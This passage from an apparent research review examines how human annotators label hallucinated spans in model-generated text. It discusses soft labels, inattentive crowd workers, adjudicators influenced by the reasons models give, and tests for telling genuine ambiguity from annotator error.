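The study does not compare the deletions with the labels token by token, so it does not test whether rewriters followed the soft label or the hard label. The totals suggest that they followed neither closely. There were 269 tokens per answer that at least half of the rewriters deleted, but only 195 that at least half of the annotators highlighted, so at least 74 of the 269 were missing from the hard label. All four rewriters deleted 157 tokens per answer, but the annotators were unanimous on only 30, so at least 127 of the 157 had a soft label below 1. The team has published all 600 rewrites, so other researchers could calculate how often people delete text with a soft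 label of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. If the deletion rate rose steadily with the soft label, that would support using soft labels, while a jump at 0.5 would support hard labels.

One answer in the data shows that soft labels can fall below 1 for different reasons. A model listed the films of the director Andrei Konchalovsky and ended with a title followed by nonsense such as "18% white". All four rewriters deleted the nonsense, though some annotators had left it unmarked or had skipped a percent sign or a bracket. Not all the rewriters changed the director's name, because the question and the answer transliterated it differently and people disagreed about whether that was an error. One rewriter also overlooked a wrong film. The film and the name therefore both have soft labels below 1, although only the name's spelling was open to real question.

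### Hotel summaries and inattentive workers

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short promotional summaries that language models wrote from hotel descriptions. They ran two separate campaigns. Only the first treats the share of annotators as a signal, and the 124 crowd workers took part in the second.

In the first campaign, 30 people judged each of 120 summaries as a whole. Everyone also judged a summary with an obvious hallucination, and the team discarded the judgements of those who missed it, leaving 19 to 22 per summary. For each summary, the team used the share of people who reported an error. When the team read the summaries, they found that people had agreed about blatant errors and split over subtle ones, such as whether "pool" meant a swimming pool or a pool table, or whether 10 km counts as close. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation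 Quality Annotation* found a similar pattern in translations, where separate rounds of human marking agreed less on minor errors than on major ones.

The highest overlap between rounds in that 2026 paper was an F1 of 0.51, so even repeated marking of translations leaves a lot of disagreement.

Automatic measures give some independent support for treating the share of people who reported no error as a signal. That share had a rank correlation of 0.67 with a model's estimate of whether the description implies the summary, and 0.63 with a count of the words the two texts have in common. Neither measure used the judgements, so the share must depend partly on the text.

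In the second campaign, 124 crowd workers marked spans in 496 new summaries, with two workers per summary. Each worker also received two hidden checks. One was a summary that wrongly described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey, and 76% of workers marked an error in it. The other was a summary that the team had confirmed to be free of errors, and only 51% left it unmarked. The published paper reports that 33% of workers passed both checks, while a July 2025 preprint by Schmidtová and colleagues gave 24%. Experts from the hotel company then reviewed 60 of the marked spans, 20 for each type of error, and found no error in 32 of them.

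These checks show how inattention can look like doubt. If the share of workers were the soft label, the Dubai summary would get 0.76 and the clean one 0.49, although the right values are 1 and 0. A reader who saw only the 0.49 would conclude that the clean summary was highly debatable. More workers of the same kind would not help, because the share would stay around 0.49.

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose that a share c of workers ignore the text and mark an error with probability m, while a share t of the attentive workers think that there is an error. The expected soft label is

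s = (1 − c)t + cm.

For the clean summary, t is 0, so cm = 0.49. For the Dubai summary, t is 1, so 1 − c + cm = 0.76. These equations give c = 0.73 and m = 0.67, which means that only 27% of workers responded to the difference between the two texts. If the attentive workers were evenly split on a summary, its soft label would be 0.63. All possible soft labels fall between 0.49 and 0.76, and a label of 0.49 could mean either that the text is clean and many workers are inattentive, or that attentive workers are evenly split.

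The figures for c and m are based on two summaries, and real workers don't divide neatly into two groups. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that many false marks came from people who couldn't find a fact in a long description and marked it as an error. If two workers miss the same fact, both may mark it, and a correct statement then gets a soft label of 1.

Independent false marks would be just as misleading with only two workers per summary. If each worker has a 49% chance of marking a clean summary, both leave it unmarked 26% of the time, both mark it 24% of the time, and only one marks it the other 50% of the time, which would look like an even split.

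The correlation between the shares and the automatic measures was much weaker in this campaign, at 0.22 for the model that had reached 0.67. The team attributes the drop to the coarseness of the data, since only three values are possible: zero, one or two workers reporting an error. But sorting a perfect ranking into three equal groups lowers its correlation only from 1 to 0.94, and uneven groups would usually preserve most of the correlation too. Differences between the two sets of summaries may explain some of the remaining drop, and noise from the workers probably explains much of it.

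The first campaign's screening was also incomplete. A single planted error can catch annotators who mark nothing, but not those who mark something in every summary. If such annotators remained, they would have raised all the shares by a similar amount without changing their order. The shares could then be useful for ρ but still too high for determining a majority label or measuring calibration.

Judgements about whole summaries can hide further disagreement about spans. In the second campaign, the F1 between the two groups of workers was only 0.28 to 0.34, even when any overlap between spans counted as a match. Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood (2026) likewise found in *HotelCheckSpan*, the team's follow-up dataset, that annotators can agree about an example but disagree about its spans.

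### Adjudicators who saw the models' reasons

If many of the marks come from inattentive people, a second look should correct them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries with yes-or-no labels, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases in which the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 in SummEval.

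When both models disagreed with the original label, the final label matched theirs in 15 of 21 cases (71%) in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 (87%) in SummEval. The adjudicators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the conflicts in QAGS-C and 83% in SummEval. They called most of the summaries hallucinated, so they would often have agreed by chance. Chance-corrected agreement, estimated from the proportion of each label among the final labels, is about 0.57 for both collections.

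Two of the paper's authors adjudicated. They saw the original label, which came with no reason, alongside each model's reason and the span it had flagged. Regrouping the published results for both collections by who had reported a hallucination shows a large difference.

| Who reported a hallucination | Reason and span shown | Final decision agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, but not the original label | yes | 43 of 44 |
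| One model and the original label | yes | 22 of 23 |
| One model alone | yes | 29 of 34 |
| The original label alone | no | 13 of 40 |

The adjudicators mostly sided with whoever pointed to a specific error, rather than simply with the models. They upheld 93% of reported hallucinations that a model had explained, but only 33% of those supported solely by the unexplained label. When one model alone found nothing wrong, they agreed with it in only one of 23 cases.

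This has two possible explanations. The models may have found real errors that the original annotators missed but that are easy to confirm once someone points them out. Or a fluent reason may have persuaded the adjudicators to accept a weak objection, especially since the adjudicators worked from their own definitions of hallucination. The study can't separate these explanations, but a comparison with adjudicators who saw no reasons would have helped.

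The original labels may also have differed in strength. SummEval's label counts a summary as hallucinated if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency, like the any-mark rule. QAGS-C uses a majority of three for each sentence. Where only the original label marked a hallucination, the final decision overturned 21 of 29 cases in SummEval and 6 of 11 in QAGS-C. The difference is too small to prove much with so few cases, but it is in the direction one would expect if many SummEval labels rested on one expert's doubt. The experts' separate scores could show whether the overturned labels were those based on a single expert's score.

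The procedure for settling disagreements also favoured the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, five votes decided the label: the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. When both models opposed the original label, one adjudicator's vote was enough to overturn it. The adjudicators initially disagreed on 5 cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval. Even if the models had won all of these by a split vote, both adjudicators would have independently agreed with them in at least 10 of the 21 QAGS-C cases and 38 of the 63 SummEval cases. The tie-break therefore can't explain the whole result, but 71% and 87% are upper estimates of how often both adjudicators agreed with the models.

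Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% under the new labels. This measure isn't independent, because the adjudicators had read Gemini's reasons and its vote could decide a label. Disagreement between a model and people doesn't by itself show which is wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2026), which covers texts generated from data, translation errors and propaganda, found only moderate agreement between models and skilled annotators, but the two made errors at similar rates.

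### How much comments change an expert's mind

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how reading someone else's reasons affects adjudicators' judgments. They recruited medical experts to review 834 sections of chatbot answers to health questions. Earlier annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on nearly all of these sections. The experts judged each section first without comments, then again after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5 about possible errors.

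The experts reported an error in 65% of their first judgements and in another 20% after reading the comments. Nearly a quarter of the final error verdicts (20 of 85 percentage points) therefore came only after someone had described the error. For about 12 of those 20 points, the expert had first asked for more research. For the other 8, the expert had first found no error. Most of the errors in this second group were minor.

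Reading a comment can correct an oversight or create a false belief, and the 20% includes both. The procedure also allowed judgements to change only from no error to error, because an error reported at either step counted. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could unduly influence experts, and that their design does not distinguish slips from true disagreement.

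Expert review did not eliminate disagreement. When two medical experts judged the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but in almost all of those cases both saw an error. Of the 24 sections where at least one expert saw no error, there were only two where both saw none.

Reviewing only disputed text also misses cases where annotators agree but are wrong. Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 check *MedExpert*, a collection of medical answers, and medical experts confirmed an error in 51 of 65 sections that the original annotators had left unmarked. A soft label of 0 may mean that the text is correct or that every annotator missed the error.

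### Telling ambiguity from error

None of these studies can identify the cause of a particular disagreement, but together they suggest tests that could. The table shows the expected result of each test.

| Cause of disagreement | Same person marks again | Written reasons | Hidden checks | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | usually the same marks | several reasons hold up | passes | experts also split |
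| Unclear guidelines | usually the same marks | people apply different rules | passes | experts split until the rule is clear |
| Gap in expertise | often the same mistake | a reason contains a factual error | passes easy checks | experts favour one side |
| Carelessness | marks often change | reasons are missing or withdrawn | fails | experts favour one side |

**Repeat annotation** separates stable differences between people from inconsistency within one person. Suppose that two annotators disagree on 30% of phrases, and that an annotator who marks the same phrases again some weeks later changes 15% of the decisions. If person i marks a phrase with probability pᵢ, two of that person's independent decisions differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For two people drawn at random, the probability is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the pᵢ. Averaged over people and phrases, the first quantity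 divided by the second is the share of disagreement that comes from inconsistency:

0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

The other half comes from differences that persist. These may reflect an annotator's habits, such as always marking whole sentences, rather than ambiguity. Annotators who remember their first answers will also seem more consistent than they are.

Written reasons help explain the differences that persist. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels. A label counted as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepted their own explanation. Otherwise, it counted as legitimate variation.

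The same procedure could work for spans. An annotator who marks "the early 1870s" as wrong for the 1874 lighthouse, because 1874 is closer to the middle of the decade, may well stand by that reason. Another who marks "the harbour church" because they missed the reference's sentence about the church will withdraw the mark when they notice that sentence. The two spans could have identical soft labels, but only the second mark would count as an error.

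Self-review can't detect a confident misunderstanding, because an annotator who believes a false fact will accept the same reason twice. Explaining every span is also expensive. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and check the explanations instead, which is cheaper but again raises the question of whether the models' judgements can be trusted.

Attention checks need both a planted error and a clean text, as the hotel study shows. They should also resemble the real task. A promise of New Jersey views from Dubai catches someone who isn't reading, but it doesn't test whether an attentive person can find a wrong date in a long document. With only two checks, someone who marks each text with probability one half passes both 25% of the time. With three planted errors and three clean texts, the chance of passing all six is under 2%.

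Comparing agreement across types of error can also help rule out carelessness. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026) had four annotators mark problems in research papers. Their chance-corrected agreement on tokens was 0.83 for citation formatting but 0.33 for weak connections between ideas. The same people marked both, so general inattention is unlikely to explain the gap. The figures come from only ten documents, but the comparison needs no further annotation once each error has been labelled by type.

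Researchers can test whether clearer guidelines reduce disagreement by changing a rule and measuring agreement again. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) argues that much of the ambiguity in summary benchmarks comes from not specifying how much outside knowledge a summary may use. It proposes a separate category for statements that need outside knowledge to verify, such as that Tesla makes the Model S when the source mentions only the car. If annotators who had split between "hallucinated" and "supported" all choose the new category, the old rule caused the disagreement. If they remain split, the text itself may be ambiguous.

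Expert review can reveal gaps in knowledge if the experts can say they don't know enough. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts asked for more research in 12% of their first judgements, and professional fact-checkers did so in 35%. Without that option, many would have had to guess, and their guesses would have looked like opinions. Knowledge may also explain why Liu's participants from outside computer science deleted 25% more text, since most had studied the humanities and many of the questions were about history or art. But this was one of nine comparisons under the first three hypotheses, so the difference could be due to chance.

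Experts should give a first verdict before they see anyone else's reasons, so that researchers can see who changes their mind. Some of the reasons they then read should be plausible objections to text known to be correct. If experts accept 30% of these false objections, they would probably accept a similar share of the real objections to correct text, and the researchers could estimate how many labels had changed because of persuasion alone.
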